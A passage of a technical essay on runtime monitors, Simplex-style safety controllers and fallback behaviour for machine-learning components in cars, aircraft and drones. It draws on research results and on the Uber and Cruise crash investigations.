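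*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the strict definition of learning, which requires one number of training examples to be enough for every case. If the number can differ from case to case, several problems that were impossible to learn become learnable. This is encouraging for research but less useful for a safety argument, since engineers may not know in advance how many examples their case needs.

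Anomaly detection has improved faster in practice than the theory might suggest. Dietterich credits deep learning and large vision models with major advances, but notes that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. Adelard adds that all these methods assume the training data have the same distribution as the data in operation. If the developers collected unrepresentative data, the error affects both the component and its monitor.

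### Health monitors

A health monitor looks inside the component for signs of uncertainty. The simplest version uses the confidence score. An image classifier produces a raw number z for each class it knows, and the softmax formula turns these into positive scores that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest score is below a threshold τ:

maxₖ pₖ < τ

If the raw numbers for car, bicycle and pedestrian are 4, 1 and 0, the score for car is 94 percent. The formula does not justify reading this as a 94 percent chance that the object is a car. Doubling all three raw numbers would raise the score to 99.7 percent, even if the network were right no more often than before. Adelard warns that such values are at best approximations, and that engineers should not treat them as probabilities or base reliability calculations on them.

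Confidence scores also have a weakness in object detection, because a detector that misses a pedestrian completely may produce no detection to score. Other health monitors avoid this by checking for unusual patterns of activity inside the network, or by changing the input slightly and checking whether the answer stays the same. But nearly all of them are part of the component or depend on its outputs, so Adelard considers them subject to many of the same doubts as the component.

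### Setting the threshold

Every score needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way of choosing one with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers first collect n calibration inputs that they did not use for training and on which the component was right. They calculate a warning score for each, such as the distance above, and put the scores in order. If they will accept false alarms on a share α of such inputs, they set the threshold q at the score in position

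⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1 percent, q is the 990th smallest score. For a new input on which the component is right, the guarantee is then

P(score > q) ≤ α

This holds for any network and any score. It assumes only that the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source.

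The assumption fails when conditions change, which is often when a monitor is most needed. The guarantee is also an average, so false alarms could be much more common at night than by day. Most importantly, it limits false alarms but not missed failures.

To limit missed failures, engineers would have to calibrate the threshold on failures. They would collect n failures, calculate the score for each, and set the threshold low enough that a new failure of the same kind goes undetected with probability at most α. This requires at least 1/α − 1 recorded failures. With fewer, only a threshold that raises an alarm on every input can guarantee that limit.

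The monitor in the earlier example, which must miss no more than one failure in 100,000, would need 99,999 recorded failures. At one failure every 10,000 hours, the component would take about a billion hours to produce them, as long as the test the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers could shorten the wait by provoking failures deliberately, but these might not resemble those that occur in service.

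Conformal methods are more practical for modest targets. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that a component's specification could include such bounds and the conditions in which they apply. When those conditions don't hold or the uncertainty is too large, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of passing on a doubtful answer as fact.

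### Behaviour monitors

Behaviour monitors check whether the component's outputs stay within bounds that engineers know to be safe. A fixed rule about speed or distance can do this without machine learning, but it detects dangerous commands and may miss wrong perceptions. To recognise every wrong output, a monitor would need the right one for comparison. Adelard points out that if a conventional program could compute the right answer for every input, developers would use it instead of the AI.

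Failures are much easier to detect when checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. If an AI system proposes designs for a machine part, engineers can test each one in a conventional computer model before anybody builds it. The AI can then fail most of the time without doing harm. A pedestrian detector cannot be checked this way, because checking whether the road is empty is the same problem the detector has to solve.

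Many behaviour monitors therefore check whether outputs are consistent, for example by looking for a detected object that suddenly disappears or changes class. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares monitors that check whether a driving model's stated reasoning agrees with the path it plans. A rule-based monitor took only 2.1 milliseconds for a typical check but had the lowest F1 score, 0.38. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Some monitors instead use an AI model, and the fastest of these could make more than ten checks a second, enough to cover every plan.

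A monitor that checks for consistency cannot detect an error that the component makes consistently. If the component overlooks the same pedestrian in every image, its output does not change and the monitor raises no alarm.

### Results on roads and runways

Yatbaz and colleagues tested health monitors on CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in lidar data. They used 6,019 moments from recorded drives, and in 15 percent of them CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The best monitor was a small network trained to predict such misses from CenterPoint's internal activity over the previous second and a half.

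| Share of moments with a missed road user that the monitor flags | Share of other moments that it flags wrongly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | 92–95% |

The last row covers all the trained versions, and none of them did well at 95 percent coverage. At that level, the monitor would flag nearly 80 percent of all moments, and only 18 percent of its alarms would be genuine. CenterPoint missed something 15 percent of the time anyway, so an alarm would provide hardly any information.

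Simpler methods did worse. The distance score wrongly flagged 87 percent of the good moments at the same coverage. The confidence score was less accurate than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain both more objects that the network misses and more that it recognises with high confidence. Looking at several moments in a row was only slightly better than looking at one.

Not every miss in this test would have been hazardous, since an object missed at one moment may be detected half a second later. The monitor could therefore catch a larger or smaller share of the hazardous misses than the table shows. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a lightweight extra signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

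The runway study by Dario and colleagues compares three kinds of monitor on the same images. The first is the environment monitor that checks the aircraft's position. The second, also an environment monitor, measures four properties of the image, such as its brightness, and rejects values that are extreme compared with the training data. The third, a health monitor, checks whether the network's internal numbers fall within the ranges they had when it detected runways correctly. The test used 2,212 artificial images of 79 runways that the network had never seen, and the network made an error on 20.2 percent of the images.

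| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Aircraft position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal state | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors catch largely different errors, so together they catch nearly as many as the sum of what each catches alone. But the combined system still misses half of the errors and wrongly rejects 31 percent of the 2,212 images. Among the results it accepts, 17.7 percent are still wrong, which is not much better than the 20.2 percent without monitoring. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

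In a second experiment, the researchers added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the pictures. The monitor of image properties rejected every picture with heavy noise, including the few on which the network was right, but it caught only about 16 percent of the errors under one type of blur at medium strength. The network was wrong on 82 percent of the pictures with heavy noise, and the health monitor caught only 6 percent of those errors. The noise that misled the network also disturbed the internal numbers on which the health monitor relied, which shows why a monitor's independence from the network matters.

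*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a much better result. In driving tests, its monitor detected 29 of 31 failures that the network had given no sign of, and it raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification the monitor was checking. These results suggest that detection can work well when engineers can write down what counts as a failure. But the samples are small, so the true detection rate could be as low as 79 percent. The paper's upper limit for false alarms is 3.6 percent of normal scenarios, which would be a lot for a car in daily use.

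### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
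| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and every output had a normal form. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Part of the failure therefore came from rules that engineers had written rather than from anything the system had learned.

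A consistency monitor could have used the changing classification as a warning sign. A calculation from the speeds and braking limits in the NTSB's report shows that the car would have stopped short of her if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact. That left about three seconds after the first detection, during which the classification changed several times. But the record of one crash cannot show how often classifications change on ordinary drives when there is no danger. If they change often, a monitor that reacted to these changes would have stopped the car constantly.

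Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so when the software recognised an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, not when this delay began. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The system had detected the danger, but too late to give the fallback time to work.

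The car, a Volvo, had a more independent safeguard in its own automatic emergency braking, but this was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

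Uber changed its software after the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, the sensor data were good enough to prevent the crash, and the failure was detectable in principle, though not by the system Uber had on the road.

### Is partial detection enough?

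Adelard concludes that engineers should not currently rely heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors. It recommends making the AI more robust to unusual inputs and thoroughly examining the consequences of such errors in the hazard analysis. The experiments support this advice, since existing novelty detectors are far from perfect and even a perfect one would miss errors on familiar inputs.

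A monitor may still be useful if it misses some errors. Together, the three runway monitors caught about half of the network's errors, and the rest of the system can avoid acting on those. False alarms may also be tolerable if they occur mostly in rare conditions. Dario and colleagues make this point about fog and sensor noise, where rejecting most images has little effect overall because such images are rare.

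This is a good reason to install monitors, but it does not satisfy the detection condition for the most critical functions. Catching half of the failures can at best halve the harm they cause. That might be enough for a component already close to its target. But a component that fails once in 10,000 hours would still fail undetected once in 20,000 hours, which is far too often for an airliner's critical functions.

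## Checks that use no machine learning, and when they hand over control

A monitor can check whether the system could still be kept safe if a learned component's next output were bad, without judging whether the component is right. For a car approaching a wall, this check requires only the distance to the wall, the car's speed and the strength of its brakes. While the car can still stop in time, it doesn't matter whether the neural network perceives the wall correctly. Shortly before it would be too late to stop, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller, which brakes.

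Engineers call this runtime assurance. People in many fields have reinvented the idea, so it also goes by names such as safety filtering, sandboxing and emergency braking (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace it to a 1994 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues, who wanted a safe way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

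- The untrusted controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe.
- The trusted controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- The decision rule looks at the state of the system and selects one of the two controllers.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, uses power steering to explain how a main system and its backup divide the work. Drivers must be able to steer even when the power fails, so the car needs a mechanical backup. The backup does not have to make the wheel easy to turn, because that affects performance, not safety. A backup that meets only the safety requirements can be much simpler than the main system, which makes it easier to make reliable. The slides recommend this over building several full versions, because a fixed budget would leave less effort for each.

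A neural network is well suited to be the untrusted controller because the safety argument, like Winther and Fredriksen's, treats that controller as a black box. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification does not get harder as the controller gets more complex, and that engineers can retrain or otherwise change the controller without repeating the verification. In their 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues add an underlying Simplex layer to vehicles and drones that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

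### The recoverable set and the switching rule

A system that has not had an accident may already be unable to avoid one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. No controller can stop it before it hits the wall. The decision rule therefore has to account for future states as well as the present one.

Let x be the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and let A be the set of all states that break no safety limit. Let φ(t; x) be the state the system reaches if the trusted controller takes over at x and runs for t seconds. The recoverable set is then

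R = {x : φ(t; x) is in A for all t ≥ 0}

The recoverable set R contains the states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. It depends on that controller and on the hardware, so a car with better brakes has a larger recoverable set.

At regular intervals, the decision rule computes which states the system could reach before the next check, whatever the untrusted controller does. If all of these states are in R, the untrusted controller may continue. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over immediately.

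To see why this works, suppose the system is in R at one check. If the untrusted controller continues, the system will still be in R at the next check, because the rule allows it to continue only when that is guaranteed. If the trusted controller takes over, it starts from a state in R, and by definition it can keep the system safe from there. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so a system that starts in R never leaves A. This result holds even if the neural network is badly trained or an attacker controls it.

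For a simple system, engineers can calculate R in advance, so the monitor only has to evaluate a formula. For a complex system this may be infeasible, so the monitor instead simulates the trusted controller's manoeuvre from the current state. Because the simulation must be finite, the monitor checks that the manoeuvre ends somewhere permanently safe, such as a standstill for a car, a holding circle for an aeroplane or a suitable orbit for a spacecraft. Longer simulations are less reliable because noise and model errors accumulate.

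### Stopping distance and sensor range

For a car with an obstacle ahead, the recoverable set depends on the stopping distance. If the car is moving at speed v, the brakes take t seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

With t = 0.3 s and a = 6 m/s², the car needs 23 metres to stop at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 84 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Doubling the speed makes the total distance 3.6 times as long, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

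The monitor has to act before the gap shrinks to d, since the untrusted controller might accelerate until the next check. If the car is driving at 30 m/s and can accelerate at 3 m/s², a monitor that checks ten times a second has to take over when the gap is about 89 metres, which is 5 metres more than d. A monitor that checks once a second has to take over at about 132 metres.

Sensor range then limits speed. If the sensors can confirm that the road is clear for only r metres, the car must be able to stop within r. Setting d equal to r and solving for v gives the highest speed:

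v = √(a²t² + 2ar) − at

| Distance the sensors can confirm is clear | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 25 m | 56 km/h |
| 50 m | 82 km/h |
| 100 m | 118 km/h |
| 200 m | 170 km/h |

These figures leave out the extra margin for the time between checks. If fog cuts the range from 100 metres to 50, the car has to slow from 118 to 82 km/h, even if its neural network is working perfectly.

The calculation also assumes that the obstacle is standing still in plain view. A child who runs out from between parked cars may first appear well inside the stopping distance, and the trusted controller can then only reduce the speed of the impact. To cover such cases, engineers must assume where people might appear and how fast they move, and the car must drive more slowly past parked cars.

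### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if the monitor measures the state correctly, its model of the system's motion is right, and the switch works.

An error in the model can cause a crash. Suppose the monitor assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s², but a wet road reduces this to 3 m/s². A car travelling at 30 m/s that begins an emergency stop 84 metres from an obstacle will then hit it at 21 m/s, or 76 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to model a range of possible behaviour and count a state as recoverable only if the trusted controller can cope with the whole range. In this example, the monitor would have to assume 3 m/s² unless it could measure the road's grip. The stopping distance it allows at 30 m/s would rise from 84 to 159 metres, even on dry roads.

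Measuring the state correctly is harder when the monitor may need machine learning, for example to locate pedestrians on public roads. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that the standard Simplex design has a backup for the controller but none for the software that interprets the sensor data. If that software misses a pedestrian, the decision rule treats the road as clear and leaves the untrusted controller in charge.

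The switch and the monitor need protection from the software they supervise. If everything runs on one computer, a crash in the untrusted software could stop the monitor too. The monitor could also contain mistakes, and so could a second monitor added to watch it. Supporters of Simplex therefore keep the switching logic simple enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system's safety but does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

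### Aircraft and drones

The Boeing 777 is a precedent for this design, though not for using it with machine learning. Jackson and colleagues, citing a 1998 paper by Y. C. Yeh, explain that the 777's main flight controller is complex and highly optimised. A second controller uses the control laws of the older and simpler 747, and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design.

In the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the untrusted controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

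Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system repeatedly projects the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

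The system's requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third, because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision coming, would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

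These priorities leave gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also select smaller buffers for low flying, which reduces protection. False alarms would not annoy an AI pilot, so engineers could set wider margins, but unnecessary recoveries would still interrupt its mission.

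For drones, the simplest check is a geofence, a boundary around the airspace in which the drone may fly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is controlled by AI and counts as safe as long as it stays inside the fence. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI. Neither has to recognise anything in a camera image. The same method works for many robots, which can operate inside "virtual cages". But a geofence protects only what is outside it, so it does not prevent a collision with another aircraft inside.

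A drone flying fast towards the fence has to turn or stop before reaching it, so the decision rule again needs a recoverable set. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) studied this with a simulated six-rotor drone in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*. The drone's fallback turns off the motors and opens a parachute, which ends the flight. They let a program learn the decision rule by trial and error, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the fence and α for opening the parachute. If the drone had only one last chance to open its parachute, it should do so whenever the probability of leaving the fence was greater than α. Raising α therefore lets the drone finish more missions but makes it cross the fence more often.

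The learned rule outperformed one designed by hand. Lazarus and colleagues limited it to a weighted sum of a few quantities, including velocity, wind and the distance to the nearest edge, because a deep neural network would have been too hard to verify. Engineers can read such a rule, but its weights come from training, so it formally meets a strict ban on machine learning only if they verify it after training and treat it as an ordinary formula.

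According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the 2017 version of ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses surrounding complex components with conventionally engineered ones. The conventional components check the system's behaviour during flight against its required properties, or against simpler, more cautious versions of them, and the system takes corrective action if a check fails.

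Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. Fenn and colleagues explain that when a monitor checks a complex function, engineers can typically develop the monitor to level A and the function only to level C. This assumes that losing the function is less dangerous than letting it give wrong outputs. They also warn that simple range checks may not be enough to show whether an AI's output is safe, and that more complex monitors are harder to verify.

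### A neural network with a trusted backup

Nesti and colleagues built two systems in which Simplex supervises a neural network. In the first, a small network balances a pole upright on the end of a rotating arm, and the trusted controller is a standard linear one. The state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The researchers approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions:

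xᵀPx < 1

Here P is a fixed table of numbers, chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible without including states the linear controller cannot recover from. The result is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and rises as the pole becomes less stable. The monitor switches to the linear controller when the result reaches 1 and back to the network when it falls below 0.1. This gap keeps the system from switching rapidly back and forth. In one test, somebody pushed the pole, the network made it less stable, and the linear controller brought it back.

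Computing the check's formula took at most 0.4 microseconds, while a full cycle through the network took between 0.3 and 4 milliseconds, just within the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor also checks for fresh outputs from the network, so it can detect late answers.

However, the monitor used the pole's current state, not a prediction of its next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, because a single bad command could carry the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a state it could not recover from. They left it out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they never saw the problem occur. They also simulated states on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and the linear controller recovered from all of them. These results are good evidence that the system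 is safe, but they are weaker than the proof.

The second system was a small rover that drove along a corridor. Its monitor used ordinary code to reduce the lidar data to three distances, one ahead and one to each side. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two lidar readings. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. The monitor raised no false alarms and missed no obstacles in these tests, but the course was only about 20 metres long.

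### The cost of a safety margin

A monitor has to hand over control early enough for the trusted controller to act, but doing so often makes the system slower or less useful. Large safety zones at the sides would have caused many unnecessary stops in the rover's corridor, which was about two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues made these zones smaller, partly because the network normally could not order more than 1 m/s. Simplex is supposed to work without such assumptions about the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack broke this one. The rover still avoided the walls, but the argument for its safety was weaker at the sides than at the front, where the researchers had tested the zones at nearly full speed.

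One way to reduce the cost is to correct the untrusted controller's command instead of replacing it. If the controller asks for u*, the monitor chooses the command u that makes

‖u − u*‖²

as small as possible while keeping the system in a recoverable state. A car that follows too closely would then get slightly less acceleration instead of full braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is smoother for passengers and machinery, but it needs more computation and a more complicated monitor.

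Another way is to add a layer between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown, like the limitation system that Bloomfield and Rushby describe in nuclear plants. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, but the limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Designers can also change the task. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track does not need to recognise other road users, so a simple check may be enough.

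Jackson and colleagues think no conventional monitor for ordinary roads can be simple enough to verify while also avoiding needless interventions and preventing collisions in typical conditions. In snow, for example, a lidar detects snowflakes as well as cars, and a monitor that treated them all as obstacles would stop the car on an empty road. If the monitor reacted only when at least 10 percent of the lidar's points showed something nearby, it could miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

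Their solution is to make the untrusted system prove that the road is clear. It selects a set of lidar points, each showing that a beam travelled a certain distance without hitting anything, and sends them to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor checks that every point is far enough away and that the points cover the car's path without large gaps. If neighbouring points are never more than, say, 20 centimetres apart in either direction, any obstacle more than about 20 centimetres wide and tall would have blocked at least one beam. In snow, the untrusted system can use complex software, including machine learning, to find beams that passed between the flakes. The monitor's check does not depend on how those beams were found. To stop the untrusted system from submitting fake points, the lidar would sign each one with a secret code. The trial version did not sign points, but in a separate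 test, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds.

This makes a pedestrian detector easier to check, because the monitor only has to confirm that nothing large is in the way, without recognising a pedestrian. But the certificate describes the road at one moment, so it cannot show that a pedestrian at the kerb will stay there. The car still has to predict what people will do, or drive slowly enough to stop if they step out.

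## What counts as a fallback, and when falling back causes harm

A monitor that hands over control in time is useful only if the fallback can then act safely. If the fallback stops a car on a level crossing, the passengers are in danger however good the monitor is. A fallback therefore needs a safe state, enough time to reach it, sensors and actuators (such as brakes, motors and valves) that keep working on the way, and the ability to stay there until normal service returns.

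The Camry's limp-home mode usually has all of these, since the driver can slowly reach a place to park, and a parked car can wait indefinitely. The ability to wait is easy to overlook. On 4 July 2026, holiday traffic in San Francisco trapped Waymo's driverless taxis, which idled until their batteries were empty and then blocked the road for hours, as Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. No component had failed in the way the limp-home argument describes, but a car that stops after such a failure and waits for help can also wait only as long as its battery lasts.

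Fallbacks can work in three ways. Stopping is the simplest, but it requires a safe state nearby. Continuing in a degraded mode gives the system time to reach a safe state further away, if the reduced performance is good enough to get there. Handing the function to another channel, such as a second flight-control computer, lets the system continue normally, but somebody has to build and maintain a second system that can do the job. Many designs combine these approaches. A car might switch to a second computer, drive slowly to the next exit and then park.

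### How far away the safe state is

The right kind of fallback depends mostly on whether a safe state exists and how long it takes to get there.

| System | Safe state | Time available or needed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Standing on the track | Usually a minute or two to stop | Brakes that engage when power or signal is lost |
| Car on a motorway | Standing on the shoulder | Seconds to minutes to reach it | Brakes, steering and a way to check the next lane |
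| Airliner | On the ground after landing | Minutes to hours to reach it | Flight controls that keep working |
| Ventilator for a patient who cannot breathe | None with the machine off | A few minutes before brain damage | Another ventilator or a hand-operated pump |
| National power grid | None that keeps users supplied | Seconds to correct a serious imbalance | Reserve power, or cutting off some users to save the rest |

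Stopping a train is usually safe, but if it catches fire in a tunnel, it is often better to drive it out, because passengers can escape more easily in the open. Shutting down a power grid can protect generators and cables from damage, but it endangers people by cutting power to hospitals and traffic lights.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the safe state is usually called a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering society SAE defines levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must take over when the system signals them to, whereas a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

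*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that a "minimal risk condition" means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk does not have to be as low as possible, and SAE excludes safety from the scope of the document that defines the term.

In a 2022 article for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that the definition is also circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state the driving system can achieve in the circumstances, the system always achieves it. A car that can only stop in its own lane would count as level 4, although this has long been the standard example of level 3.

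Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best state the driving system can reach with whatever still works. The "expected" condition is the state it should reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle, if the driving system itself were working properly. If a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and it cannot reach the shoulder, stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may have to stop in its lane because it cannot detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping there may be the attainable condition, but the expected condition is still the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

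As Smith acknowledges, the proposal is hard to apply because somebody has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and it is unclear on which side a brake actuator belongs. But the limp-home argument depends on something like the expected condition, because otherwise any car with working brakes would meet the fallback condition, wherever it stopped.

Regulators face the same problem. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules used the term "mitigated risk condition", which does not imply that the risk is minimal. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, noted that manufacturers would not have to report cases in which a car reached this condition in an unsafe place.

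### Planning so that a fallback stays possible

A fallback that is safe at one moment may be dangerous a few seconds later. If a delivery drone's camera system fails, the drone can land safely in a field but not on a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Even before anything fails, their planner accepts an action only if the system could still recover after losing perception.

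The method assumes that a neural network estimates the system's state, such as its position, and that some simpler measurements, such as speed, stay accurate when the network fails. Engineers choose the largest estimation error the planner must tolerate. They also define a recovery set S of states in which the system can remain safe using only the simpler measurements. For the drone, S could contain every state in which it has landed in a field, because it then needs no camera to avoid obstacles.

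At each step, the planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that doesn't use the network. Let F(k) be all the states the system could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, allowing for every tolerated estimation error and for disturbances such as wind. As before, let A be the states that break no safety limit. The planner looks for the best normal plan that satisfies three conditions:

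- F(k) lies within A for k = 0, 1, …, T
- F(T + 1) lies within S
- both plans begin with the same action

Because the two plans share their first action, the rest of the fallback plan still leads to S after the system has taken that action. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the system follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, the planner computes two new plans from the new position. Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a valid pair of plans and the monitor raises the alarm by the time an error first exceeds the tolerated limit.

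The proof therefore depends on the monitor, which Sinha and colleagues calibrate on recorded failures with the conformal method described earlier. If engineers have recorded n failures and choose a risk δ, the guarantee for a whole run is

P(no safety limit is broken) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1)

As with other conformal guarantees, guaranteeing a very small risk would require an impractical number of recorded failures. The guarantee also weakens if conditions in service differ from those during calibration, by an amount that is hard to bound.

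Sinha and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In one test, a drone's position estimates became random while it was landing by camera. An ordinary planner crashed the drone. The fallback-safe planner had it break off the landing and climb into open space, which required only its orientation and velocity. In another, the drone had to cross a road. The fallback-safe planner kept a landing on the near side possible, slowed the drone, and let it cross only after finding a path from which it could always land on one side or the other. A planner that looked for a fallback only after the failure had to crash-land the drone on the road. Both tests assumed a perfect monitor.

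The third test used a realistic flight simulator and an imperfect monitor. A network estimated how far a taxiing aircraft was from the runway's centre line and which way it was pointing. The researchers had trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor with 100 runs and tested it on another 900. With the risk set at 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80 percent of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed.

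These are good results for a monitor calibrated on so few runs, and they avoid the high false-alarm rates of the road and runway monitors described earlier. But the task was easier, because the fallback only had to brake and the weather that caused the failures came from the same mix in calibration and testing. The system cannot return to normal operation once it has fallen back. The simulation also counts a stopped aircraft as safe, although on a busy runway another aircraft might be about to land. The planner guarantees that the system can reach S, but engineers still have to decide correctly what belongs in S.

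### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped on top of her. Then it started its fallback, which was to pull over. Koopman pieced together the sequence from an investigation report that Cruise had commissioned:

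| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian, and its software classifies the crash as a side collision |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the taxi back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the taxi is moving |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the taxi down |
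| 8.8 | The taxi comes to its final stop |

It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car pulled over because the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision. Pulling over safely required locating the pedestrian, but the fallback relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of her. The lidar had a poor view of the area next to the car. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never classified them as belonging to a person.

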